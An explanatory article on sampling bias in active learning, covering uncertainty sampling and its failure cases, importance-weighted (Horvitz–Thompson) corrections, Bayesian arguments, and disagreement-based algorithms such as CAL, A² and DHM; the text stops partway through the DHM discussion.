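# Sampling bias in active learning and importance-weighted corrections

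## Learning from labels that the learner chooses

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learning algorithm chooses the examples that a person, or some other source of answers, will label. Ordinary supervised learning, called passive learning when contrasted with active learning, uses labelled examples drawn at random. By choosing well, an active learner can sometimes reach the same accuracy with a small fraction of the labels. However, its labelled examples no longer resemble the data it will be used on, a mismatch called sampling bias. Survey statisticians faced the same problem long ago and corrected for it by weighting each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the sample, a method that active learning researchers have adopted.

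Reducing the number of labels needed is worthwhile because labelling data takes far more work than collecting it. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that marking the phonemes in recorded speech can take 400 times as long as the recording, so a trained linguist may need nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) reports that it took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years to label ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million pictures behind much of the progress in image recognition.

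### Risk and the random sample

An example consists of an input x, such as an email, and a label y, such as "spam". Examples come from an unknown probability distribution P, the population. The learner picks a hypothesis h, a rule that predicts a label for each input, from a fixed set H called the hypothesis class, such as all straight-line boundaries or all settings of a given neural network. A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures how wrong each prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right.

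The learner's aim is a small population risk, the average loss over everything that P can produce:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from P.

With the simple loss above, this is just the error rate. Nobody can compute it, since nobody knows P. What the learner can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over the n labelled examples it holds:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If every example is drawn from P, each term in that sum has expectation R(h), and so does their average. The empirical risk is then an unbiased estimate of R(h), as Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. By the law of large numbers, it also converges to R(h) as n grows.

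Strictly, this covers one hypothesis fixed in advance. A learner that searches all of H for the smallest empirical risk needs the estimates to be accurate for every hypothesis at once, or it may pick one whose empirical risk is low only by chance. The estimates are accurate in this sense when the class has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Zhu notes that passive learning succeeds for exactly those classes. The whole argument assumes that the examples come from P, and an active learner gives up that assumption.

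### Pools, streams and uncertainty sampling

An active learner sees inputs without their labels and chooses which labels to request. Each request, called a query, asks for the label of one example. In the pool setting, all the unlabelled inputs are available at once, and the learner can rank them before querying. In the stream setting, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must immediately decide whether to query each one. Settles finds that the pool setting is much more common in applications, while the stream setting is better suited to devices with little memory. Some of the theory also lets the learner create its own inputs. Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, but many of the generated images contained no recognisable symbol, which made them hard for a person to label.

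Perhaps the most common rule for choosing is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale introduced in 1994. The learner queries the example that the current model is least sure about. With two possible labels, that is the input whose predicted probability of being positive is closest to one half. With more labels, there are several versions of the rule. One picks the input whose most likely label has the lowest probability, another picks the input with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities, and a third picks the input with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across the labels. With two labels, all of these pick the same input.

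Settles illustrates the appeal of letting the learner choose its labels with 400 points from two overlapping clusters. A straight-line classifier reached 70% accuracy from 30 random labels and 90% from 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, accuracy after 30 queries was 73% with random labels and 81% with uncertainty sampling. These are teaching examples, and uncertainty sampling can also keep a learner stuck on a wrong answer.

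### Twenty labels instead of a million

In the standard example of active learning, each input is a single number. Every number below an unknown threshold is labeled −, and all others are labeled +. The hypothesis class is the set of all possible thresholds.

A passive learner labels random points. Only the nearest point on each side of the true threshold matters, because any threshold between those two fits the data. With n random points, the gap between them holds roughly 1/n of the population, so reaching an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε labels, or about a million labels for an error rate of one in a million.

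The active learner draws the same million points but leaves them unlabelled. In order, their hidden labels are a run of −'s followed by a run of +'s, so the learner only needs to find where the labels change. It queries the middle point. If the answer is +, every point to the right must also be +, and the change lies to the left. If the answer is −, every point to the left must also be −, and the change lies to the right. The learner then repeats this on the remaining points, halving them each time. Since log₂(1,000,000) is about 20, it can determine all million labels with about 20 queries. *Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta) gives this comparison.

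Those 20 queried points are not representative of the population, however. If the true cut-off is at the 30th percentile, a hypothesis that places it at the 31st misclassifies 1% of the population. But binary search spends most of its queries close to the 30th percentile, and about eight of the 20 land between the two cut-offs, so the hypothesis's empirical risk on the queried points is near 40%. This does not harm binary search, which never uses the empirical risk. It relies on the absence of noise, which lets one label determine all the labels on one side of it. The unrepresentative sample can, however, mislead a learner that fits a model by minimising its average loss over the queried points.

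The large saving in labels also doesn't extend to every hypothesis class, even without noise. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, places the inputs on a circle and uses straight lines that cut it as the hypotheses. The true labelling might be + everywhere, or + everywhere except on one small arc that holds a share ε of the population. About 1/ε such arcs fit on the circle without overlapping, and a query in one doesn't show whether another contains − labels. The learner has to check the arcs more or less one by one, so choosing its queries doesn't help. If both labels are common, a few random queries find one of each, and binary search then finds the two boundaries. In the worst case, a pool-based learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels for linear boundaries in two or more dimensions. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning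 with Membership Queries*, contrast this with a learner that can create its own inputs, which again needs only about log(1/ε) labels in two dimensions.

### The best hypothesis in the class

A learner is consistent if its error rate approaches that of the best hypothesis in H as the number of labels grows without limit. Even that hypothesis may have a high error rate, depending on the problem.

In the realizable case, some hypothesis in the class makes no errors, as with the noiseless threshold. An agnostic analysis does not assume this. A model is misspecified when its class does not contain the true relation between inputs and labels. A problem can fail to be realizable even when the model is well specified. Suppose the labels follow a true cut-off, except that chance flips one in ten. Every threshold then makes errors, but the class still contains the right rule, so the problem is noisy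 and the model is well specified. Now suppose the + labels occupy only a middle stretch of the line, with no noise. Thresholds are then misspecified, and the best threshold gets one region right at the expense of another. Which threshold is best depends on how many examples fall in each region, so a learner that changes the mix of examples may change which one is best.

The meaning of "realizable" varies between papers. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) studies methods that fit a smooth stand-in for the error rate, and it uses "realizable" to mean that the function class contains the function with the smallest population value of that stand-in loss. Labels can still be noisy under this definition.

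Theorists first studied the noise-free case, then moved to the agnostic one when the noise-free case came to seem too restrictive. Early agnostic results were discouraging, since active learning could not in general do much better than passive learning without assumptions about the noise. According to Dasgupta, if the best hypothesis has error rate ν and the VC dimension is d, any active learner needs on the order of dν²/ε² labels to come within ε of ν on the hardest distributions, while a passive learner needs on the order of dν/ε². At best, active learning therefore needs about ν times as many labels as passive learning on those distributions. If the best hypothesis errs 10% of the time, that suggests something like a tenth of the labels, a much smaller reduction than from a million labels to 20.

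For about two decades, it was unknown whether an agnostic active learner could always use fewer labels than a passive one. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that it can. For every hypothesis class, the leading term in the number of labels is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to ν, the error rate of the best hypothesis in the class. Exponential savings are still limited to fairly simple classes with little noise.

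### Unrepresentative inputs, wrong labels, and selection by label

A labelled sample can mislead in several ways that people often confuse. For example, a town council might want to know what share of adults cycle to work.

A survey about cycling may interview too many students. The inputs are then unrepresentative, but the answers within each group are still what a random sample of that group would give. Interviewers may instead tick the wrong box, which produces wrong labels even if people are chosen at random. Or cyclists may be more willing to respond than other people. Whether an answer enters the sample then depends on the answer itself, and the survey overstates cycling even among students.

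In symbols, let s = 1 mean that an example enters the sample. Where only the inputs are unrepresentative, the chance of selection may vary with x but, once x is known, not with y:

P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x).

The share of each kind of input changes, while the relation between input and label stays the same. Kimura and Hino give this as the condition under which reweighting by the input x alone corrects the sample. Zadrozny's *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* brought the general problem from econometrics into machine learning.

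In classical active learning, the sampling bias affects only the inputs, because the learner decides whether to query a label before seeing it. The decision can depend heavily on the labels of earlier examples, as it does in uncertainty sampling, but given the current input and the history so far, it doesn't depend on the current label. The labels can also be noisy, as long as the noise is the same as in the population. If an annotator labeled the clear positives and skipped the rest, the labels would be biased too, because whether an example was included would depend on its label.

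### Weighting by the inverse of the chance

Suppose the town has 5,000 students and 5,000 other adults, and that 60% of the students and 20% of the others cycle to work, so the true figure for the town is 40%. The council interviews one student in ten and one other adult in a hundred, or 500 students and 50 others. If their answers match the true rates exactly, 300 students and 10 others say yes, and the plain average is 310 out of 550, or 56%.

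Weighting each answer by the number of people it represents corrects the bias. Each student had a one in ten chance of being interviewed, so a student's answer counts for 10 people, and everyone else's counts for 100. The estimate is then 300 × 10 + 10 × 100 = 4,000 cyclists among 10,000 adults, or 40%.

An example's importance weight is its frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the sample. Students make up half the town but 500 of the 550 interviews, so each student gets a weight of 0.55 and everyone else gets 5.5. The ratio between the weights is still ten to one, and the weighted average is again 40%.

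Survey statisticians call the general formula the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952), though *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014) also credits Narain, who published in 1951. It estimates the population total of a quantity y by adding up yₖ/πₖ over the sampled units, where πₖ is the probability that unit k enters the sample. Unit k contributes yₖ/πₖ with probability πₖ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is yₖ, and the expected sum is the true total. With equal probabilities, the formula reduces to scaling up the ordinary sample average, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* shows.

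Nothing in this requires y to be a survey answer. Put the loss ℓ(h(x), y) in its place, and the weighted average over a skewed sample becomes an unbiased estimate of the population risk. Kimura and Hino write it, with p for the population's distribution of inputs and q for the sample's, as

E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · ℓ(h(x), y)] = R(h).

When an active learner queries at random with probabilities it sets itself, those probabilities are known, so it can weight each label by the inverse of its query probability.

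The weights correct only the mix of inputs. If non-students who cycle had been twice as willing to talk as those who don't, a third of the 50 non-student answers would have been yes instead of a fifth, and the weighted estimate would have been about 47%. More interviews would not have corrected this error. The weights also give some answers much more influence than others. If one non-student changed their answer, the estimate would shift by a percentage point, compared with a tenth of a point for a student.

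The formula also needs every πₖ to be above zero. If the council had interviewed only students, it could not have learned anything about the rest of the town by weighting their answers. Uncertainty sampling has the same problem, because at each step it queries the input whose predicted probability is nearest one half and gives all the others no chance of being chosen.

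## How chosen queries lead a learner to the wrong answer

In uncertainty sampling, the learner starts by fitting a model to a few randomly chosen, labelled examples. It then queries the label of the unlabelled input it is least sure about, adds that example to the labelled set, refits the model and repeats. If the model separates the classes with a boundary, the queried input is usually the one closest to the boundary. The initial random examples roughly resemble the population, but the labelled set resembles it less as queries add more points near the boundary.

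The danger is that the model can be confidently wrong about inputs far from the boundary. Its confidence there comes from the distance alone, even if nobody has ever labelled an example nearby. Only a label from that region could correct the error, but the learner doesn't request one because the model's confidence is high. Such errors can therefore last indefinitely, while errors close to the boundary get corrected quickly.

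### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta shows this with thresholds, which again predict − below a cut and + above it. The inputs fall into four groups, here called A to D from left to right.

| Group | Share of population | True labels | Errors with the cut in the middle of C | Errors with the cut between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | − | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5% | + | 5% | 0 |
| C | 5% | left half −, right half + | 0 | 2.5% |
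| D | 45% | + | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

No threshold classifies every point correctly, because the + points in B lie to the left of the − points in C. The best cut falls between A and B and misclassifies only the left half of C.

Suppose the initial random sample contains only points from A and D, which together hold 90% of the population. Any cut between them fits the labels, and a learner that places it about halfway puts it in C. The learner then queries the nearest point, which is also in C. A + label moves the cut left and a − label moves it right, so every later query also falls in C, and the cut closes in on the place where C's labels change. The learner is not consistent, because its error rate there is 5%, twice the best achievable, and more labels only locate that place more precisely.

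The active learner can't detect the problem from its own labelled data, because the final cut classifies every labelled point correctly. A passive learner with 1,000 random labels would have about 50 points from B and 25 from the left half of C. On that sample, the cut in C would make about 50 errors and the better cut about 25, so the passive learner would choose the better cut.

Whether the active learner falls into the trap depends on its initial random sample and the size of the pool. A sample of 10 points misses B about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a sample of 50 misses it about 8% of the time. In a pool of 10,000 points, C holds about 500, and once the learner has labelled all of them it has to look elsewhere. If the supply of points is unlimited, it never looks elsewhere. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse when the data has many features, because a group like B then has more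 places to go unnoticed. Methods that keep every hypothesis not yet ruled out, instead of only the best one, avoid this trap.

### Missed clusters in text classification

Langford uses the same example in *Active Learning* and adds that the problem occurs in practice. Much of the early evidence comes from sorting documents by topic. The relevant documents often form several clusters. For example, articles about war might cover several unrelated conflicts. A learner whose first examples come from one cluster can learn the edge of that cluster well and never query the others. Researchers call this the missed cluster effect. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen studied it in Reuters news stories in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (2006). After 100 rounds of active learning, about a third of the relevant documents were still in missed clusters. They also found that the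 bias makes it hard to tell whether a classifier has learned a topic at all, and gave evidence that no general and efficient remedy exists.

The same researchers then tried to find the missing documents. In *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007), they ran uncertainty sampling on 43 Reuters categories, starting each from five relevant and five irrelevant documents and making 200 queries. They measured precision, the share of accepted documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that are accepted. Missing a cluster lowers recall but may not lower precision. Precision was higher than recall in 38 of the 43 categories, and one category had 84% precision with 23% recall.

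In a category coded GVIO, a classifier trained on all the labels had 77% recall, while uncertainty sampling reached 54%. Low recall alone doesn't prove that the learner missed a cluster, because a classifier with few relevant examples may simply be too cautious. A search of the pool gave better evidence. After 50 queries, the researchers picked out terms characteristic of the labelled documents and searched for documents containing any of them. Relevant documents were about 15 times as common in the results as in the pool, and the classifier was rejecting most of them. When the researchers restricted later queries to such results, GVIO's recall rose by 28% in relative terms. The average gain over all categories was 5.1%, and the three largest categories lost a little accuracy.

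A learner can also miss a whole class. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, tested this on named entity recognition, the task of marking names in text, such as those of people and diseases. They merged news stories with biomedical texts so that mentions of cancers were common, names of people were rare, and no sentence contained both. Starting from 20 sentences with no names of either kind, the learner missed names of people for more than 4,000 words of labelling when it queried single words, and for almost 30,000 when it queried whole sentences. Throughout that time, it had high confidence in its wrong predictions for those names. Someone who stopped labelling early would have had a classifier that was decent at recognising cancers but couldn't recognise people.

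Tomanek and colleagues built that collection to provoke the failure. In the two ordinary collections they used, 26% and 31% of the sentences with the more common type of name also contained the rarer type, so a learner that queried whole sentences found examples of the rarer type by accident. The harm from the bias therefore depends partly on what else each query contains.

### Descending the error rate

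Despite these failures, uncertainty sampling sometimes beats training on every available label. Lewis and Gale, who introduced it, found that in six of ten text categories, a classifier trained on 999 chosen examples scored better on average than one trained on all 319,463. In *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) explain both the failures and the successes with one mechanism.

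Zero-one loss, the loss that simply counts errors, is hard to minimise directly, and most learners minimise a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, which for linear models is convex: shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips to get stuck in. Stochastic gradient descent is a method that minimises a loss by many small downhill steps, each computed from one or a few random examples. Mussmann and Liang show that adding one example z and refitting amounts to such a step. If θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the substitute loss, then

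θ_new = θ_old − P⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ_old),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and P is a matrix that rescales the step (the "preconditioning" of the title). When z is a random example, the average gradient is that of the population's substitute loss, as one would expect.

When z comes from near the boundary, the average gradient points somewhere else. Consider what happens to the error rate when the boundary moves slightly. Only the points that it sweeps across change their predicted label, so the error rate falls if more of those points become right than become wrong. They are the same points that uncertainty sampling queries. Each one pushes the boundary towards classifying it correctly, and all push about equally hard, because the slope of the substitute loss hardly varies so close to the boundary. The majority wins, and the boundary moves in the direction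 that reduces errors. For queries from a narrow band whose width is set by r, the result is

E[∇ℓ(z, θ)] = η · ∇Z_r(θ),

where η is a positive number and Z_r is a slightly smoothed version of the population error rate that approaches the true one as r shrinks. The equation is exact for losses that are straight lines near the boundary and needs a small correction for the logistic loss.

The learner therefore still minimises the substitute loss on its labelled set, but its choice of queries makes it descend the error rate. This helps when the model is misspecified and the parameters with the lowest substitute loss don't have the lowest error rate. But descent only leads to a nearby low point, and the error rate can have several, as in Dasgupta's four groups. A cut in the middle of C has an error rate of 5%. Moving the cut left raises the error rate to 7.5% in the gap between C and B, and the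 rate only falls to 2.5% after the cut has passed all of B. A learner that descends from the middle of C therefore can't reach the 2.5% cut.

Mussmann and Liang created four clusters of unequal size in two dimensions, arranged so that a straight line could misclassify any one of them and get the other three right. This gave the error rate four local minima, at about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Random sampling led to the one at about 20%. Uncertainty sampling could lead to any of the four, depending on which two labelled points it started from, so its error rate could be half that of random sampling or double it.

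They then made 2,860 runs on 22 real datasets, with random starts of between 2 and 7,000 labels, and continued each run until almost nothing new was left to query. Some runs ended with a lower error rate than training on the full dataset. On most datasets, though, uncertainty sampling had the higher average error rate at most starting sizes. Larger starts reduced both the average error and the variation between runs, which supports using more labels for the random start than the single example per class that some studies used. The theory guarantees only that the learner converges to a point where the smoothed error rate is flat, and it requires the penalty on large parameters to grow with the label budget.

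### A wrong boundary from a suitable model

No threshold fits the data in the four-group example, but Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning* that a learner can go wrong even when its model suits the data exactly. Their learner averages the labelled examples in each of two classes of numbers and places the boundary halfway between the two averages. It always queries a point exactly on the current boundary.

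Suppose the averages are −1 and 1, each from three examples, which puts the boundary at 0. The learner queries 0, and the label is the left class. That class's average moves from −1 to −0.75, and the boundary moves to 0.125. Each such query pulls one average inwards, and Penzel and colleagues prove that the gap between the averages shrinks to zero, so the boundary always converges, though it may converge to the wrong place. The left average only moves right, and if it passes the best boundary, the learner can never return there. Chance labels near the boundary can cause this, but only when the classes overlap; otherwise the learner is consistent.

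In 1,000 simulated runs of 500 queries each, the best boundary became unreachable in more runs as labelling went on, and more often when the classes overlapped more. In another 10,000 runs with overlapping classes, uncertainty sampling gave slightly more stable boundaries than random sampling for the first few queries. After that, its boundaries stayed scattered, while those from random sampling kept converging on the right place. Uncertainty sampling did better when the classes did not overlap.

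The failure is partly specific to this learner, which estimates the average input in each class from inputs it chose for being near the boundary. Logistic regression doesn't estimate those averages, because it models only how the label depends on the input. Penzel and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why uncertainty sampling does poorly with neural networks, but their proof covers only one-dimensional inputs.

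Inconsistency doesn't show up in an ordinary pool, because active and passive learners end up with the same labels once the pool runs out. To test logistic regression, Loog and Yang therefore put each queried example back in the pool so that sampling could continue indefinitely, and they saw the substitute loss on new data rise as labelling continued. Li (2020), in *Sampling settings in active learning for investigating inconsistency*, repeated this 1,000 times per setting on artificial data and found that the learner eventually alternates between two points that lie close together on either side of the boundary and have opposite labels. Adding a copy of one shifts the boundary towards the other, which then becomes the next query.

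Li also let the learner query points exactly on its boundary, as Penzel and colleagues did. With two overlapping classes, this gave a higher error rate than random sampling. The rising loss, however, depended on the penalty on large parameters, which had a fixed size and so counted for less as labels accumulated. When Li scaled the penalty with the number of labels, the loss no longer rose. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from the fixed penalty, which does harm only when the sample is biased.

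In another of Li's tests, one class lay in the middle of the line and the other on both sides. The learner queried around one edge of the middle class and did not query the far cluster until it had queried every point in the other two. Its error rate was still near 25%, about the best a single cut can do there, because even the best cut misclassifies one of the outer clusters. So missing a cluster does no harm when no hypothesis in the class could have done better by taking it into account.

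### Small budgets and many features

When labels are few, choosing which examples to label can work worse than picking them at random, even without noise or a missed cluster. *Uniform versus uncertainty sampling* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2022) studies logistic regression with fewer labels than features, on data that a straight boundary separates perfectly. Many boundaries then fit all the labels, and training picks the one with the widest margin, or distance to the nearest examples.

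In the theoretical model, one feature determines the label and the others are irrelevant. Random examples from the two classes usually differ clearly in the informative feature, so the widest-margin boundary relies on it. Examples close to the true boundary hardly differ in that feature, so the learner separates them by accidental differences in the irrelevant ones. With d features and n labels, the bounds on how much the classifier relies on irrelevant features grow like √(d/n)/M, where M is roughly the average distance of the labelled points from the true boundary. Querying near the boundary makes M small. Better uncertainty estimates don't solve this, because a learner that knew the true boundary and queried the points closest to it would have the smallest M. Such a learner also performed worse than random sampling in the experiments.

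Țifrea and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on 15 real datasets, with 100 random starts for each and budgets of up to a quarter of the number of features. On every dataset, random sampling was more likely to do better over a significant part of that range. Uncertainty sampling with some random queries mixed in showed the same trend. Removing the quarter or half of the data closest to the boundary made uncertainty sampling much better, as the theory predicts. With enough labels, uncertainty sampling generally overtook random sampling, so the method fails at small budgets but is not inconsistent. People use active learning, though, because their budgets are small. Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners*, ran about 1,000 text classification experiments with varying datasets, classifiers, text representations and batch sizes, and found that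 active learning helped only in a narrow set of circumstances.

### Confidence estimates from a biased sample

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 80% of the inputs it rates 80% likely to be cats are cats. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, argue that active learning adds a difficulty because the model learns its probabilities from the labelled set but must use them to rank the pool, which earlier queries have made different from that set. If the probabilities are wrong on the pool, the learner requests its next labels for uninformative examples. When the researchers randomly rescaled the outputs of a network learning to read handwritten digits, uncertainty sampling gave worse calibration and lower accuracy than their own method.

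That method queries the examples on which it estimates the model is worst calibrated, using ordinary uncertainty to break ties. To estimate calibration for an unlabelled example, it finds labelled examples with similar predicted probabilities and compares the predictions with their labels. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the method ended with 81.9% accuracy, against 79.6% for uncertainty sampling and 77.9% for random sampling, averaged over ten runs. Its expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.165, compared with 0.188 and 0.200. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, it was again the best calibrated but tied for accuracy with BADGE, an existing method that selects queries that are both uncertain and diverse.

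The same results give little evidence that biased queries leave a model worse calibrated in the end. A quarter of the way through labelling, plain uncertainty sampling had a calibration error at most 0.01 larger than random sampling's on three of four image collections. By the end, its error was smaller on all four. The experiments are stronger evidence that better calibration leads to better queries than that biased queries ruin calibration.

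The repair also depends on labels the learner already has. In Dasgupta's example, a learner stuck in C has no labels from B. The labelled points with the most similar predictions come from A and the left half of C, and all of them are −. The estimated mismatch for B would therefore be small and would not prompt the method to query B.

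## Conditions under which the bias does no lasting harm

In the four-group example, no threshold fitted the data, and the learner kept only its best threshold and queried points near it. Changing either condition can prevent lasting harm. If the model can represent the true relation between inputs and labels, an unrepresentative set of inputs need not distort what the learner concludes. If it can't, the learner can still reach the best hypothesis in its class by keeping every hypothesis that might be the best and querying points where they disagree. It can also choose only which cluster of inputs to query, and pick a point within that cluster at random.

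### A correct model

An active learner chooses its queries before it sees their labels, so only the mix of inputs is unrepresentative. The blog post *Training data bias caused by active learning* illustrates the consequence with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the k labelled examples closest to it. If k grows with the number of labels n, but more slowly than n, the neighbours get closer to the input and their most common label becomes the most likely label at that point. The classifier's error rate then approaches the lowest that any classifier can reach. Querying some regions more than others affects only how fast this happens, provided the learner keeps querying in every region where inputs occur. Without those queries, an input's neighbours never get close.

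A model with few parameters can manage with less coverage if it is correct. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the average value of y is x². Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the learner queries only those below 0.5. If it fits the curve y = βx², it finds β = 1 and predicts correctly everywhere, including the half it never queried. If it fits the straight line y = βx, it finds β = 0.375, whereas representative inputs would have given 0.75. Leaving out noise, the line's average squared error over the population is then 0.059 instead of 0.0125.

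Bayesian statistics offers a general form of this argument, which MacKay (1992) made in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, a paper on choosing the measurements with the highest expected information. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting w of its model's parameters and updates it as labels arrive. After a series of queries, the posterior probability is

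P(w | data) ∝ P(w) · ∏ₜ P(xₜ | earlier data) · P(yₜ | xₜ, w).

The first factor inside the product describes how the learner chose its query. That choice depends on earlier data but not on the unknown w, so the factor is the same for every w and cancels when the learner scales the probabilities to add up to 1. This leaves the prior and the likelihood, which is the probability that each w gives to the observed labels. According to the likelihood principle, data bear on w only through the likelihood. On this view, it doesn't matter how skewed the queries are, so there is nothing for weights to correct.

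The calculation assumes that some w is true. MacKay acknowledged that the selection criteria in the paper all depended on a correct hypothesis space, and that this might prove to be their main weakness. With many labels, the posterior concentrates on whichever w has the lowest value of

E_q[−log P(y | x, w)],

where q is the distribution of the queried inputs. If the model contains the true relation, the true w gives the lowest value at every x separately, so it wins under any q that can tell it apart from the others. If the model is misspecified, the winning w depends on q. The straight line came out at 0.375 because half of the inputs counted for nothing. Bayes's rule finds the line that is most probable on the assumption that one of the lines is true, and that need not be the line that predicts best over the population.

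Sloman and colleagues measured the harm from sampling bias in Bayesian adaptive design, a method that experimenters in psychology, medicine and other fields use to choose their next measurement. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 queries each, in which the true curve was a quadratic. When the model was a quadratic or a cubic, adaptive queries reduced the loss faster than random ones, and both ended near the model's lowest possible loss. When the model was a straight line, adaptive queries led to a higher final loss than random ones.

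The excess loss also grew with the degree of misspecification, which the researchers measured by how far the best-fitting model's predicted distribution was from the true one. The same skewed sample did more harm when the model fitted worse. The researchers had expected a more misspecified model to do more harm by choosing worse queries, but in linear regression the most informative queries don't depend on the labels, so the choice of queries couldn't have caused the extra harm.

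The excess disappeared when the model assumed ten times as much noise. Better queries weren't the reason, because reusing the queries from the low-noise model gave nearly the same improvement. Part of the explanation is that the loss is the negative log probability of new observations, so predicting a wider spread reduces the loss when the model's centre is off. Assuming more noise makes a wrong model less overconfident without necessarily giving it a better line. It also weakens the conclusions an experimenter can draw from limited data.

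The pattern also appeared in a simulated study of gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The model assumed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. Adaptive queries did no harm when the simulated people followed that theory, but they led to a higher loss than random queries when the people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. This effect was less closely linked to the degree of misspecification. Experimenters use such methods to measure a person's appetite for risk, so a biased parameter can itself be a wrong finding.

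### Querying wherever hypotheses disagree

A learner that can't trust its model needs a different protection. The basic method comes from Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, and researchers call it CAL after their initials. It assumes that labels have no noise and that some hypothesis in the class is perfect. CAL works with the version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with every label so far, and handles each input in a stream as follows:

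1. If all hypotheses in the version space predict the same label for the input, CAL adopts that label without a query.
2. If any two of them disagree, CAL queries the label.
3. After a query, CAL removes every hypothesis that predicted the wrong label.

To check whether hypotheses in the version space disagree on a new input, the learner can run an ordinary learning algorithm twice, once with the input labeled + and once with it labeled −, each time looking for a hypothesis that also fits all the labels so far. If both runs succeed, the hypotheses disagree, and if only one does, the learner can infer the label from it. This avoids listing the version space, which is usually far too large to list.

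If a learner of thresholds has seen a negative label at 0.2 and a positive label at 0.9, only thresholds between those points fit the data, so CAL queries only inputs in that interval. Labeling a random input from the interval removes at least a quarter of it on average. Binary search removes half, so CAL needs more labels, but the number still grows only as log(1/ε).

Cohn and colleagues contrasted this with a single neural network that queries wherever its output lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The positive region in their test had two separate parts, and the initial random sample contained no positive example from the right-hand part. After ten rounds of queries, the network had concentrated on the left-hand part and missed the other entirely. Its output measured only its own uncertainty, and other networks that fitted the same labels would have disagreed about the right-hand side.

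CAL can miss the best threshold when no hypothesis is perfect, as the four-group example shows. Once CAL has labels from A and D, the version space contains all the cuts between them, and CAL will query inputs from both B and C. If a + from B arrives first, CAL keeps only the cuts to its left and ends up with the best threshold. But if a − from the left half of C arrives first, CAL discards every cut to the left of that point, including the best one, and ends up in the middle of C. Since B is twice as common as the left half of C, CAL makes this error a third of the time.

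### Discarding hypotheses only on statistical evidence

*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) introduced A², short for "agnostic active", the first active learning algorithm that tolerates any form of noise or misspecification. In each round, A² draws random inputs from the region where the remaining hypotheses disagree and queries the labels of all of them. It uses these labels to compute lower and upper bounds on each remaining hypothesis's error rate in that region. It discards a hypothesis only if its lower bound is above the smallest upper bound, which means that some other hypothesis is almost certainly better. Once the region's share of the population has halved, A² starts a new round with a fresh sample.

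If the region holds a share D of the population, each hypothesis has a population error rate of

R(h) = D · (error rate inside the region) + (1 − D) · (error rate outside it).

The hypotheses that A² has not eliminated all make the same predictions outside the region of disagreement, so points there contribute equally to each one's error rate. A² can therefore compare these hypotheses using only their errors inside the region, where the labelled sample is random. Because it never has to estimate the error outside the region, A² can sometimes find a nearly optimal hypothesis with fewer labels than it would need to measure that hypothesis's error rate to the same precision.

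In the four-group example, suppose A² has eliminated every cut except those between A and D. The region of disagreement is then B and C, which hold 10% of the population. Of 100 random labels from this region, about 50 come from B and 25 from the left half of C. The cut in the middle of C gets about 50 of the 100 wrong, and the best cut gets about 25 wrong. A passive learner needs about 1,000 labels to detect the same difference.

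Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, found a simpler way to get the same protection. Their algorithm, DHM, queries or infers a label for every input and learns from all of them. For each new input, it fits one hypothesis that predicts + and one that predicts −. Each makes as few errors as possible on the queried labels while agreeing with every label inferred so far. If one makes many more errors than the other, DHM infers the label that the better one predicts. Otherwise, it queries the label.

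An inferred label may differ from the true one, because noise can give an input a label that even the best hypothesis doesn't predict. Say that DHM has inferred 900 of 1,000 labels and that 40 of those are wrong. Two surviving hypotheses make 30 and 20 errors on the 100 queried inputs. Both agree with all the inferred labels, so both would make the same 40 extra errors if DHM knew the true ones. Their totals would be 70 and 60 instead of 30 and 20, and the difference is 10 either way. In symbols, with êrr for the error rate on the labels DHM has and err for the rate on the true labels,

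êrr(h) − êrr(h′) = err(h) − err(h′).

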